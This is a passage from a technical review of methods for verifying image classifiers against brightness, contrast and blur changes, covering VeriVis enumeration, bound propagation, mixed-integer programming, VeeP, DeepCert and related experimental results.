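Adding 10.3 to every pixel and rounding gives the same picture as adding 10. Pei and colleagues use the term critical parameter values for the settings that do need checking. These form a finite, increasing list $c_1, c_2, \dots$ in which any setting between two neighbours produces a picture that one of those neighbours also produces:

$$c_i < c < c_{i+1} \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(x,c) = \phi(x,c_i) \ \text{ or } \ \phi(x,c) = \phi(x,c_{i+1})$$

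VeriVis builds the list as follows:

1. For each pixel of the original, find which pixels of the altered picture depend on it.
2. List the whole-number values that those pixels can take within the parameter range.
3. Work backwards from each value to a setting that produces it.
4. Collect these settings from all pixels, drop those outside the range, and sort the rest.

VeriVis then transforms the image with each setting on the list and runs the classifier on the result. The image is verified if all the answers match, and any mismatch is a counterexample that a person can look at. The method resembles explicit-state model checking, which verifies ordinary software by visiting every state a program can reach.

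Checking every possibility would be infeasible without a restriction to one transformation, because even a greyscale image of a digit with 28 by 28 pixels has $256^{784}$ possible versions. A brightness change has at most 511 settings, one for each whole-number shift from −255 to 255. Pei and colleagues tested shifts of up to 100 in either direction, about 39% of the full scale, for a total of 200 nonzero shifts.

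Contrast takes more work because a gain affects each pixel value differently. A gain $c$ turns the value $n$ into $m$ when $c = m/n$, so at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 ratios matter. The tested gains lie between 0.5 and 2, and 32,512 ordered pairs of different values from 1 to 255 have a ratio in that range. Many pairs share a ratio (100/50 and 200/100, for example), so only about 20,000 distinct ratios remain.

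Blur has a finite list of settings even before any rounding, because its parameter is the width of the kernel in whole pixels. The tested range for averaging blur contains nine sizes, from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10. Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, has four sizes in that range, because the image library OpenCV accepts only odd widths.

### Cost

VeriVis needs only the classifier's predictions, so the number of pictures to check depends on the transformation, its range and the image size. A larger network takes longer to process each picture but does not increase the number of pictures. In 2017, verifiers that analyze a network's internal arithmetic were much harder to apply to large networks. Reluplex, one of the best known, had handled only networks with five inputs and about three hundred neurons, according to Pei and colleagues, whereas VeriVis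 ran on full-size ImageNet classifiers. VeriVis also works on a commercial service whose network outsiders cannot inspect.

VGG-19, the slowest of the six ImageNet classifiers in the study, took 5.9 milliseconds per picture when it processed pictures in batches on a laptop with a graphics processor. A complete check of one photograph took 1.4 seconds for averaging blur, 5 seconds for brightness and 225 seconds for contrast. The number of pictures to check for brightness and contrast stays the same for larger images, but the number for rotation grows quickly. Rotations of up to 2° in either direction require up to 95,496 pictures for an image 224 pixels wide and 225,552 for one 299 pixels wide.

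When two transformations act together, VeriVis must check every pairing of their settings. Nine blur sizes and 200 brightness shifts make 1,800 pictures, which is still easy. Contrast and brightness together make 6.5 million, which would take VGG-19 almost 11 hours per photograph. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that when changes come in whole steps, a computer can enumerate one kind, but the computation grows combinatorially when several kinds occur together.

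Checking every setting of a gradual blur takes a lot of computation, even without other transformations. In Brückner and Lomuscio's formula, each of the 150,528 values in a photograph moves steadily from its sharp level to its blurred level, and the rounded picture changes whenever one of them passes a rounding threshold. If blurring moves the values by five levels on average, there are about 750,000 such changes. Checking them all with VGG-19 would take more than an hour per photograph, though using only nine kernel sizes represents blur much more coarsely.

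### How many images pass

In their largest experiment, Pei and colleagues used MobileNet (an earlier version of MobileNetV2) and 100,000 ImageNet test images. They verified 28.5% of the images under median smoothing, 31.0% under dilation, 32.8% under reflection and 34.6% under erosion. Dilation replaces each pixel with the brightest value in its neighbourhood, and erosion replaces it with the darkest. Reflection mirrors the picture left to right, top to bottom, or both.

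These four figures average 31.7%, the number given in the paper's abstract. It appears there after a description of twelve transformations, so a reader could easily mistake it for an average over all twelve, but it excludes brightness, contrast and averaging blur. Two of the three reflections turn the photograph upside down, which few applications would need a classifier to tolerate.

Of the four transformations, median smoothing is the closest to blur. The classifier gave the same answer at all four kernel sizes for 28.5% of images and changed its answer at one or more sizes for the other 71.5%. No images are left undecided, unlike in most results from mathematical proofs. Clean accuracy was 70.7%, so even if all the verified images were classified correctly, at least 42.2% of all images (70.7% minus 28.5%) were correct at first but misclassified at some kernel size. This gives an attack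 success rate of at least about 60%. The largest kernel covers 81 pixels and removes much of the fine detail, so some of these failures may be on pictures that a person would also find hard.

For brightness, Pei and colleagues count failing settings on small samples and give no such percentage. Computing one for 1,000 photographs, at 5 seconds each, would have taken less than an hour and a half.

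### Failing settings for brightness, contrast and blur

The table gives the average number of settings per image at which a system's answer changed, over ten images. For the classifiers and the commercial services, an answer counts as changed when the top answer differs from the one for the original image. The driving models output a steering angle from a single frame of road video, and their answer counts as changed when the output moves by more than 0.1 from its original value.

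| System | Averaging blur (of 9) | Brightness (of 200) | Contrast (of up to 32,512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.0 | 39.4 | 5,359 |
| VGG-19 | 2.5 | 42.3 | 3,496 |
| MobileNet | 3.7 | 23.2 | 5,208 |
| Xception | 1.7 | 21.6 | 3,219 |
| Inception-v3 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 6,725 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.0 | 43.0 | 8,596 |
| Google Vision | 3.1 | 81.9 | – |
| Clarifai | 6.0 | 25.4 | – |
| IBM Vision | 5.6 | 44.0 | – |
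| Microsoft Vision | 0.5 | 100.5 | – |
| Amazon Rekognition | 3.5 | 52.5 | – |
| Rambo (driving) | 3.6 | 89.7 | 11,936 |
| Dave-orig (driving) | 2.4 | 35.6 | 11,294 |
| Dave-norminit (driving) | 1.6 | 79.0 | 18,452 |
| Dave-dropout (driving) | 1.1 | 56.1 | 5,769 |

Every system failed at some settings of every transformation it was checked against. The ImageNet classifiers' predictions changed at 11% to 22% of the brightness shifts, but the share of photographs with at least one failure can be much higher. ResNet-50, for example, failed at 430 shifts across ten photographs. Those failures must come from at least three photographs and could come from all ten.

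The ranking of the systems is unreliable because so few images were tested. If a method verifies three photographs out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 7% to 65%. The MobileNet percentages are based on 100,000 images and have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, at least for photographs of the same kind.

Blur and brightness also differ in which settings cause failures. In one photograph plotted by Pei and colleagues, MobileNet fails at every averaging kernel larger than 6 by 6. In another, the failing brightness shifts follow no clear pattern, and the same is true of most other transformations. Trying only the strongest blur will therefore often find a failure if there is one, but trying only the darkest and brightest versions is a poor check for brightness. Pei and colleagues give these irregular failures as a reason to distrust tests that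 sample the settings.

Some of the failures are mild. A looser version of the check only requires the new answer to be among the classifier's top $k$ answers for the original picture. The number of failures drops sharply when $k$ rises from 1 to 2 and more slowly after that, so in many cases the new answer was the classifier's original second choice. Confusing an Eskimo dog with a Siberian husky, which are separate ImageNet categories, matters less than labelling a pomegranate a starfish, as VGG-16 did after a brightness change.

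Pei and colleagues report that, for combined changes, MobileNet fails at more settings than the product of the failures for each change alone. They take this as a sign that combining transformations creates new errors, but the count can exceed the product without any new kind of error. For a photograph with four failing blur sizes out of nine and 23 failing brightness shifts out of 200, the product is 92. If a pairing fails whenever either of its parts fails alone, the count is already 4 × 200 + 23 × 9 − 92 = 915. Combined changes may well cause extra failures, but showing this would require counting the pairings that fail even though neither change causes a failure alone.

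### The comparison with gradient search

Pei and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent over the same brightness range on MobileNet and the driving model Dave-orig. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations.

This comparison counts each failing setting as a violation. Gradient search moves towards a single failing setting, so it can be right about whether each photograph is robust and still find far fewer violations than checking every setting. If a photograph has 65 failing shifts and gradient search stops at the first one, the ratio is 65 to 1, although both methods have shown that the photograph is not robust.

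The averages in the table are consistent with that reading. MobileNet failed at an average of 23.2 shifts per image and Dave-orig at 35.6. If the comparison used the same ten images per model, a ratio of 64.8 would mean that gradient search found four or five failing shifts across all ten. It may have found one for every fragile image, or it may have missed several fragile images. The paper does not report on how many images VeriVis found a failure and gradient search found none, which would settle the question. In practice, gradient search is unnecessary here because checking all 200 settings takes five seconds.

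### Commercial services and driving models

VeriVis could check the five commercial services because it needs no access to their networks. Each query cost a tenth of a cent and took between half a second and a second. A full brightness check therefore cost about 20 cents and took a few minutes per photograph. Pei and colleagues did not attempt a contrast check, which would have cost up to $32 and taken about eight hours on Google's service.

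Microsoft's service had the fewest failures under averaging blur and the most under brightness changes. It failed on 1,005 shifts across ten photographs, so at least six of the photographs had a failing shift. In one blur failure, Clarifai's top label for a picture of scissors became "business".

These services choose from an open vocabulary of overlapping labels, so the test is harsher for them than for an ImageNet classifier. Google's five labels for one photograph were spider, arachnid, invertebrate, tangle web spider and arthropod. If brightening had moved "arachnid" to the top, VeriVis would have counted a failure, although both labels are correct. Some of the high failure counts for brightness may consist largely of such swaps. The results also describe the services as they were in 2017, so they are weak evidence about the models behind them now.

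Errors often carried over from one ImageNet classifier to another. Pei and colleagues infer that combining several models is unlikely to fix them.

The driving models had some of the highest counts for brightness and contrast. In one frame, Rambo, a highly placed entry in a public self-driving contest, steered 0.1° to the left before a brightness change and 25° to the right after it. Dave-dropout, one of three models based on an Nvidia design, went from almost straight to 38° right after median smoothing. Pei and colleagues chose these frames as illustrations, so they show how large an error can be but not how often such errors occur. The experiments also judged each frame separately rather than testing a car, whose steering would depend on many frames in a row.

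### Retraining on the failures

Pictures that make a classifier fail can also be used to retrain it. Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on pictures that had made it fail under averaging blur, brightness changes and small horizontal or vertical shifts, then repeated the check on ten test images. When the retraining pictures came from photographs other than those ten, the number of failing settings fell by up to 60.2%.

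That is the best result among the three transformations, but it again comes from ten images, and it counts failing settings rather than verified images. Retraining could remove 60% of the failing settings and still leave at least one for every image that had one before, so the verified fraction would not change. The paper also doesn't report the retrained network's clean accuracy. Without it, the gain is hard to judge, because a classifier can reduce its failures by giving the same answer more often, whatever the image shows.

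### Limits of the guarantee

Within its narrow scope, a VeriVis run that finds no violations is as strong as a mathematical proof. It is stronger in one respect, because it runs the actual program, including the rounding errors in the network's arithmetic, which a proof about an idealized network may leave out.

The guarantee covers changes to a stored picture. Mohapatra and colleagues classify brightness and contrast as continuous changes, which they say cannot be enumerated. Their formula clips pixel values to the valid range but never rounds them, so it does not produce the finite list that VeriVis relies on. Balunović, Baader and colleagues likewise say in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that brute force works for a finite set of pictures but fails for the uncountable set that their own definition allows. Both positions are correct under their own definitions of the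 transformation.

The continuous definition describes a real camera more accurately, because the light changes before the camera rounds. Two pixels with true levels of 100.0 and 100.4 are both stored as 100. With slightly more light they reach 100.3 and 100.7, and the camera stores 100 and 101. Shifting the original file by a whole number keeps the two pixels equal, so this picture is not on VeriVis's list. The gap is small, since a uniform increase in light gives a stored picture that differs from a listed one by at most one level per pixel. Closing it would require a proof that independent one-level changes to every pixel do not change the classifier's prediction, which VeriVis cannot provide.

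The listed ratios $m/n$ cover every picture that a contrast change can produce if the image software always rounds down, but not if it rounds to the nearest whole number. For example, the first listed gain above 1 is 255/254, or about 1.0039. With rounding to the nearest whole number, a gain of 1.003 turns pixel values of 200 and 150 into 201 and 150. A gain of 1 gives 200 and 150, and a gain of 1.0039 gives 201 and 151, so neither of these listed gains produces that picture. A complete list can be built from the gains at which the software in use switches from one pixel value to the next. That list is also finite, but a check made for one image library may not hold for another.

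For rotation and other movements of the picture, whether the method works can depend on the software used. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, note that VeriVis keeps its list short by copying each new pixel from the nearest old one. Most software blends neighbouring pixels for a smoother result, which makes enumeration infeasible.

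The guarantee also applies only to the image that was checked. Verifying a picture of a stop sign at 200 brightness levels proves nothing about a picture of the same sign taken from a metre closer. VeriVis compares each prediction with the classifier's prediction on the original image, even if that prediction was wrong, so it records a violation when brightening corrects a mistake. Where true labels exist, comparing with them instead would require no extra work, and the verified fraction would then be certified accuracy.

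## Proofs for brightness and contrast changes

Bound propagation can cover a continuous range of brightness shifts, which VeriVis cannot. The verifier computes, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on the network's values that hold for every picture in the range. If the lower limit on the original answer's score is above the upper limit on every other category's score, the network gives that answer for every picture in the range.

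The check can prove robustness but cannot disprove it, as Albarghouthi explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). If one category's score lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and another's between 0.3 and 0.4, the classifier always picks the second. If the second range is 0.15 to 0.4 instead, the ranges overlap and the check is inconclusive, because the overlapping scores may never occur in the same picture.

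### Interval bounds and the two-pixel example

The simplest limits are intervals, which give a lowest and a highest value for each number in the network. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, take the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. Intervals are fast to compute, but they treat the inputs as if they could vary independently.

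Take a picture with two pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, and a network whose score is the first minus the second. A positive score means one category and a negative score the other. A brightness shift $b$ can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and the true score is always

$$(0.6 + b) - (0.4 + b) = 0.2$$

so the answer never changes. With interval bounds, the first pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6. The score then lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. That interval includes negative scores, so it proves nothing. A score of −0.2 would require the first pixel to darken by 0.2 while the second brightens by 0.2, which no uniform shift can do.

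The remedy is to treat the shift as one shared variable, $b$. The verifier stores the pixels as the formulas $0.6 + b$ and $0.4 + b$, and when the network subtracts the second from the first, $b$ cancels and leaves exactly 0.2. Albarghouthi gives a similar example with two outputs, $2 + \epsilon_1$ and $4 + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, where each $\epsilon$ lies between −1 and 1. Taken separately, the outputs range from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 6, which overlap. Their difference is $2 + \epsilon_2$, which is at least 1, so the second output is always larger.

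### Linear bounds on ReLU units

Weighted sums keep such formulas exact, but most of the networks in this research also contain ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. If $z$ cannot be negative anywhere in the range, the unit passes it on unchanged. If $z$ cannot be positive, the output is always 0. Only when the lower limit $l$ is negative and the upper limit $u$ is positive does the unit bend the formula. Such a unit is unstable. The verifier then encloses the bent line in a triangle:

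$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

Suppose a unit subtracts 0.5 from the first pixel of the example. Its input is $0.1 + b$, which runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and the upper edge of the triangle is $0.75z + 0.075$. At $z = 0$ the unit outputs 0, but the triangle includes values up to 0.075. If a later layer subtracts this output from the winning score, the score used in the proof can be up to 0.075 lower than the true one. Such errors widen the limits in later layers, which makes more units unstable there.

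Splitting the range reduces the error. If the verifier handles shifts from −0.2 to −0.1 and from −0.1 to 0.2 separately, the unit is always off in the first part and always on in the second, so both formulas are exact. In a real network, thousands of units switch at different shifts, so one split cannot make the formulas exact for all of them. Narrower parts still leave fewer unstable units and smaller triangles, but each part needs its own proof.

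### Complete methods

Mixed-integer programming avoids the triangle's error altogether. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit a variable $a$ that must be either 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1 - a)$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$, so the constraints describe the unit exactly. If $a$ may also take values in between, they describe the triangle again. A solver then searches for a permitted image on which another category scores higher than the correct one. A brightness shift is easy to include because it adds only one variable $b$, which makes each pixel $x_i + b$. The on-off variables can make the search slow, because $n$ unstable units allow up to $2^n$ combinations.

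A complete method always reaches a decision, given enough time. Mixed-integer programming is complete, and so are solvers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou, which also reason about each ReLU exactly. Interval bounds and linear bounds are incomplete because they can fail to prove that a robust image is robust. With a time limit, a complete method also leaves images undecided, but it can decide more of them if the limit is longer.

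Tjeng and colleagues tested their method on pixel noise, not brightness. For one handwritten-digit network, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none. The method's speed depended on tight limits. When they computed the limits for every valid picture instead of only the permitted ones, the average solving time on a similar task rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

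*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) compares approximate and exact analysis of the ImageNet classifier VGG-19 on a set of slightly altered versions of a bell pepper photograph. The approximate analysis returned "unknown", while the exact analysis found a picture in the set that the network labels a strawberry.

Splitting the brightness range into smaller parts makes an incomplete verifier nearly complete, because its bounds on the scores tighten as the parts shrink. If the correct class's score leads by at least some fixed margin throughout the range, the verifier will prove it once the parts are small enough. Images are hard to verify when the correct score ties or almost ties with another at some brightness setting. In practice, a program stops splitting at some minimum width and leaves any part it hasn't verified by then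 unproved.

### Brightness and contrast as an extra layer

Many verifiers accept only a separate limit for each input, which is the description that failed in the two-pixel example. Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, gets round this by adding a layer in front of the network that turns the brightness and contrast parameters into a picture. Writing $\sigma(z)$ for $\max(0, z)$, the layer computes each pixel as

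$$x'_i = \sigma\big((1 + c)x_i + b\big) - \sigma\big((1 + c)x_i + b - 1\big)$$

The original pixel $x_i$ is a fixed number, and the inputs are $b$ and $c$. The formula reproduces clipping exactly. For example, a value of 1.3 becomes 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, and −0.2 becomes 0. The longer network has two inputs instead of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and an existing verifier can analyse it with an ordinary limit on each input.

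The extra layer helps only if the verifier keeps formulas for the pixel values as well as their ranges. With plain intervals, the two pixels in the example would leave the layer with ranges of 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6, as before. With linear bounds, both clipping units are stable for these pixels, and $b$ cancels. Pixels near black or white are harder to bound tightly. For example, a pixel of 0.9 with shifts of up to 0.2 either way may or may not clip, so its second unit is unstable and the bounds loosen before the first layer of the original network.

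Mohapatra and colleagues report their clearest figures for lightness, a measure related to brightness. It runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and colours fade towards either end. The table gives the average lightness change they could verify over 200 test images, next to the smallest change at which a grid search found an error. GTSRB is a German dataset of traffic sign images.

| Network | Separate limit per pixel | Extra layer | Extra layer and splitting | Error found by grid |
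|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 units | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 units | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| GTSRB, same network trained on altered images | 0.005 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 0.398 |

With a separate limit per pixel, the verified change is at most about 1% of the distance to a known error. The layer raises it to 18–37%, and splitting raises it to 90–93%. These networks therefore tolerated far more change than the first method could prove. The experiments use one randomly chosen wrong category for each image, so the bounds rule out only a switch to that category.

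Mohapatra and colleagues plot the verified brightness shift when contrast also changes by up to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. These ranges are narrow compared with the 40% that Li and colleagues use.

They also prove a theorem that helps explain why brightness changes are easier to verify than rotation. When a verifier based on linear bounds proves a set of pictures in a single pass, the proof also covers every mixture of those pictures. A mixture of two brightened versions of a photograph is another brightened version, at least without clipping, so the proof doesn't have to cover any extra pictures. The same holds for contrast. But a mixture of two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 can look like an 8, which a good classifier would not label as a 3. Without further refinement, their rotation proofs would have needed about 40,000 parts, whereas a few were enough for colour changes.

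### Larger networks and wider ranges

How a verifier chooses its parts matters a great deal once the network is large. Equal parts have to be small enough for the hardest stretch of the range, which wastes time on the rest. Repeated halving wastes time on parts that are still too wide to prove. VeeP, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) present in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, starts at the original image and predicts the best length for each step from the last few steps. It fits two curves. One estimates how fast the proof advances with a step of length $\delta$, in the form

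$$V(\delta) = \alpha\,\delta\,e^{-\beta\delta}$$

which rises at first and then falls, because long steps take much longer to analyse. The other estimates how far the correct score will stay ahead. VeeP takes the fastest step for which the second curve is still positive, passes it to an existing verifier based on linear bounds, and tries a shorter step if the proof fails. A wrong prediction costs time but cannot produce a false proof.

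Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's target was the distance from the original image to the nearest counterexample that a grid search could find. The table shows how much of that distance VeeP verified on average.

| Network | Neurons | Change | Nearest counterexample | Share of distance verified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | Brightness | 0.61 | 100% | 0.5 |
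| MNIST, fully connected | 50,000 | Brightness | 0.15 | 100% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Brightness | 0.42 | 100% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | Brightness | 0.41 | 100% | 88 |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | 444,000 | Brightness | 0.22 | 95% | 69 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 600,000 | Brightness | 0.42 | 92% | 130 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | Brightness and contrast | 0.56 | 99% | 26 |
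| MNIST, fully connected | 50,000 | Brightness and contrast | 0.134 | 94% | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Brightness and contrast | 0.30 | 96% | 73 |

The percentages are shares of a distance, not the fraction of images verified, but they show that few images would be undecided for any fixed range of brightness shifts. An image is undecided only if the range ends between the verified distance and the nearest counterexample. For AlexNet, this gap averages about 0.03. Each range covers shifts in one direction from the original image, so a range of 0.42 is half as wide as "42% either way".

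Much of VeeP's success comes from its choice of steps. On AlexNet, VeeP covered 92% of the distance in a little over two hours, while repeated halving with the same underlying verifier covered 6% in three hours. The 6% result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the network was fragile.

Several conditions favoured these results. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged over 50 images for most networks but only ten for ResNet18 and AlexNet. Their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were trained on attacked images, which may make them easier to verify than ordinary ones, and they replaced AlexNet's max-pooling layers because their verifier could not handle them. Verification also took a lot of computation. Each AlexNet image took 130 minutes on eight graphics processors, or about 17 processor-hours. By comparison, VeriVis checks an image's whole-number shifts in seconds.

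This AlexNet, with 600,000 neurons, is the largest network in any of these brightness experiments. Verifiers had handled larger networks for other properties. Albarghouthi mentions networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers, in a field that mostly studied limits on pixel distance. Tran and colleagues verified VGG-16 and VGG-19, but for sets of pictures that were almost single points. Each set began most of the way along the path from a photograph to a known adversarial picture and covered only the next one or two ten-millionths of that path. They conclude that methods like theirs can handle large networks only when the set of pictures is small. None of these experiments covers a large pretrained model such as CLIP or DINOv3.

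### Contrast and brightness with other changes

Balunović and colleagues' method, DeepG, handles rotation and other movements of the image as well as contrast and brightness changes. As Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe it, DeepG samples settings of the transformation, fits linear bounds to the resulting pixel values, adjusts the bounds by solving an optimization problem, and passes them to an existing verifier. Unlike rotation, contrast and brightness changes on their own barely need the fitting, because $(1 + c)x_i + b$ is already linear in $c$ and $b$ until a pixel clips.

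In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) tried to verify 100 MNIST digits on a network with seven layers of 200 units. They combined rotations of up to 2°, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%, each in either direction, a range inspired by DeepG's experiments. They verified 73% of the images when they split the rotation range into four parts, 91% with six parts, 93% with eight and 95% with ten. The time per image rose from 3 to 39 seconds. The network was the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the finer analysis.

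The paper's own contribution is a way to reuse proofs. The verifier can stop at any layer where the limits for a new part fall inside limits it has already proved safe. This cut the time from 39 seconds to 13 without losing any proofs. The combined range is still small for brightness, since a 1% change is less than three steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

### The "brightening attack" is a different property

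Some verification papers report results for a "brightening attack", which sounds like a uniform shift but lets bright pixels change independently. In the version that Tran and colleagues use, the attack actually darkens. It picks out every pixel whose value $x_i$ is at least a threshold $d$ on the 0-to-255 scale, and lets each of them take any value in

$$0 \le x'_i \le \delta\,x_i$$

With $d = 250$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a white pixel can only take values between 0 and 2.55, which are almost black, so the set does not contain the original picture. On average this affects 15 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, or 25 when $d$ is 240. The property therefore concerns digits with their brightest pixels darkened to near black. Neither this property nor robustness to a uniform brightness shift implies the other.

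The results are more useful for comparing verifiers. Tran and colleagues tested 100 digits that their networks classified correctly, with $d = 240$ and $\delta = 0.015$. On a medium-sized network, their method verified 88% of the digits and a rival method based on linear bounds verified 38%. On a small network, their method verified 71% and the rival verified 65%. A third method, which used looser shapes, verified none on any network. The small network ranks above the medium one under the rival method but below it under Tran and colleagues' method.

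### DeepCert

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, combined testing and proof to help engineers choose between classifiers. They considered haze, contrast and blur, each with a strength $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. Haze mixes every pixel with a fixed colour $C$:

$$x'_i = (1 - \epsilon)\,x_i + \epsilon\,C$$

At $\epsilon = 1$ the picture is a single flat colour. If the haze is grey or white, this is a contrast reduction of $\epsilon$ together with a brightness shift of $\epsilon C$, so a proof about haze is also a proof about one particular combination of the two. The contrast change makes light areas lighter and dark areas darker:

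$$x'_i = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{x_i - 0.5\epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}\right)\right)$$

The blur is Gaussian, with a width proportional to $\epsilon$.

They used formal proof only for haze, and testing for all three. Their proofs use Marabou, a complete solver that works with linear constraints. Haze is linear in $\epsilon$, but contrast is not, because its formula divides by $1 - \epsilon$. If the parameter is instead the gain $g = 1/(1 - \epsilon)$, the unclipped value is $0.5 + g(x_i - 0.5)$, which is linear in $g$, and ReLU units can do the clipping as in Semantify-NN. A similar change of parameter does not make Gaussian blur linear, because its weights depend on the width through an exponential.

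The first set of experiments used seven German speed-limit signs, in pictures 32 pixels wide, and six networks. Two small networks had clean accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%, two larger ones 86.8% and 86.6%, and two convolutional networks 98.8% and 98.4%. The tests found that the best choice depends on the conditions:

- Under haze, the convolutional network with 98.8% clean accuracy led until $\epsilon$ reached about 0.7, where the other one overtook it.
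- Under contrast changes, the network with 98.4% did better.
- Among the simpler networks, the one with the best clean accuracy lost its lead after only a little haze.
- The other large simple network withstood haze fairly well but coped badly with contrast changes.

In the results by category, both convolutional networks kept classifying the 50 km/h sign correctly however thick the haze became. This robustness is worthless because it comes from the networks labelling a blank picture of the haze colour "50 km/h".

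Paterson and colleagues ran the proofs on the two small networks, using 30 pictures of the 70 km/h sign. Marabou searches for a haze level between 0 and some limit at which another category scores at least as high as the correct one. If no such level exists, the picture is robust up to that limit. On all 30 pictures, proof and testing gave the same limit. The researchers also computed how far each pixel could change independently, which was a poor guide to how much haze a network could tolerate. On one picture, both networks tolerated a pixel change of 0.002, but one tolerated haze of 0.451 and the other 0.225. On another picture, the network with the smaller pixel limit tolerated more haze.

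The second set used CIFAR-10, with two small networks at 49.1% and 47.5% clean accuracy, two larger ones at about 53%, and two convolutional networks at 84.1% and 85.2%. The convolutional networks led under most conditions but fell behind the simpler ones when the blur strength exceeded 0.7. Paterson and colleagues again ran proofs for haze on 30 pictures with the two small networks, and this time one picture gave different results. It shows a truck. Testing put its limit at a haze level of 0.365, while Marabou found an error at 0.0723. The network's answers at increasing haze levels explain the difference:

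| Haze level | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.05 | Truck |
| 0.0723 to 0.15 | Automobile |
| 0.18 to 0.2 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

The test searches for the limit by repeated halving. It starts at 0.5 and, if the classification is wrong, moves down to 0.25. If the classification there is right, the test treats all lower levels as safe and searches only between 0.25 and 0.5. The truck picture's final result of 0.365 means that the search followed this path, so it never tried the levels where the network classified the truck as "automobile". The true limit was about a fifth of the one reported.

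Paterson and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires formal verification. They are right, but a better test would also have caught this error. The failing range covers at least 0.0723 to 0.15, so testing in steps of 0.05 would have found it at 0.1.

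## Proofs for blur

Paterson and colleagues tested blur but proved results only for haze. Blur is harder to encode for a verifier because each pixel of a blurred picture depends on several pixels of the original and on every weight in the kernel. For a given photograph the pixel values are fixed numbers, so each blurred pixel is a weighted sum with the kernel's weights as the unknowns. Bound propagation can keep such sums as exact formulas, as long as the weights change in straight lines when the blur gets stronger. In Gaussian blur they follow curves. On a single row of pixels, with a kernel three pixels wide, the weight of each outer pixel is

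$$w(\sigma) = \frac{e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}}{1 + 2e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

Doubling the width $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 raises this weight from 0.11 to 0.27, but doubling $\sigma$ again raises the weight only to 0.32. With three pixels, the verifier can use the weight $w$ as the strength instead of $\sigma$, because the centre weight is $1 - 2w$ and all the weights are therefore linear in $w$. With five pixels, the ratio of the outermost weight to the one next to it is $e^{-3/(2\sigma^2)}$, which rises from 0.22 at $\sigma = 1$ to 0.69 at $\sigma = 2$, so no single parameter makes all the weights vary linearly.

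A verifier can still enclose each curve between straight lines over a short range of widths, but the resulting bounds are looser. *veriFIRE* (2026), which describes a wildfire detector, instead uses an additional network trained to imitate the camera maker's blur function, because verifiers could not handle the exact function. Smoothed classifiers can provide a statistical guarantee for Gaussian blur. Most formal proofs for blur use a family of kernels that is easier to describe than the Gaussian.

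### Limits that hold for any kernel

The most general method, from *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, 2022), bounds each blurred pixel by the darkest and brightest pixels in its neighbourhood. These bounds hold for every kernel of a given size whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1, because blurring with such a kernel takes a weighted average, which always lies between the smallest and largest values averaged. One proof therefore covers box blur, motion blur in every direction and Gaussian blur of every width, provided the kernel fits in the neighbourhood.

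The limits do not cover sharpening, although Mziou-Sallami and Adjed list enhancement among the filters their method addresses. Sharpening uses negative weights to exaggerate differences between pixels, so its output can exceed the brightest pixel in the neighbourhood. For example, a kernel with weights −1, 3 and −1 turns a pixel of 0.9 between two black pixels into 2.7.

A row of three pixels with values 0, 0.9 and 0 shows how much precision the method loses. Suppose a detector adds up the three pixels, subtracts 0.5, and reports a bright spot if the result is positive. The sharp row scores 0.4. If pixels beyond the ends of the row count as black, a three-pixel blur spreads the light over the row without adding or removing any, so the sum stays at 0.9 and the score at 0.4, whatever the kernel. But the general limits allow each pixel to be anything from 0 to 0.9, so the score could be anywhere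 from −0.5 to 2.2. Because that range includes negative scores, the method can't prove that the detector still reports a bright spot.

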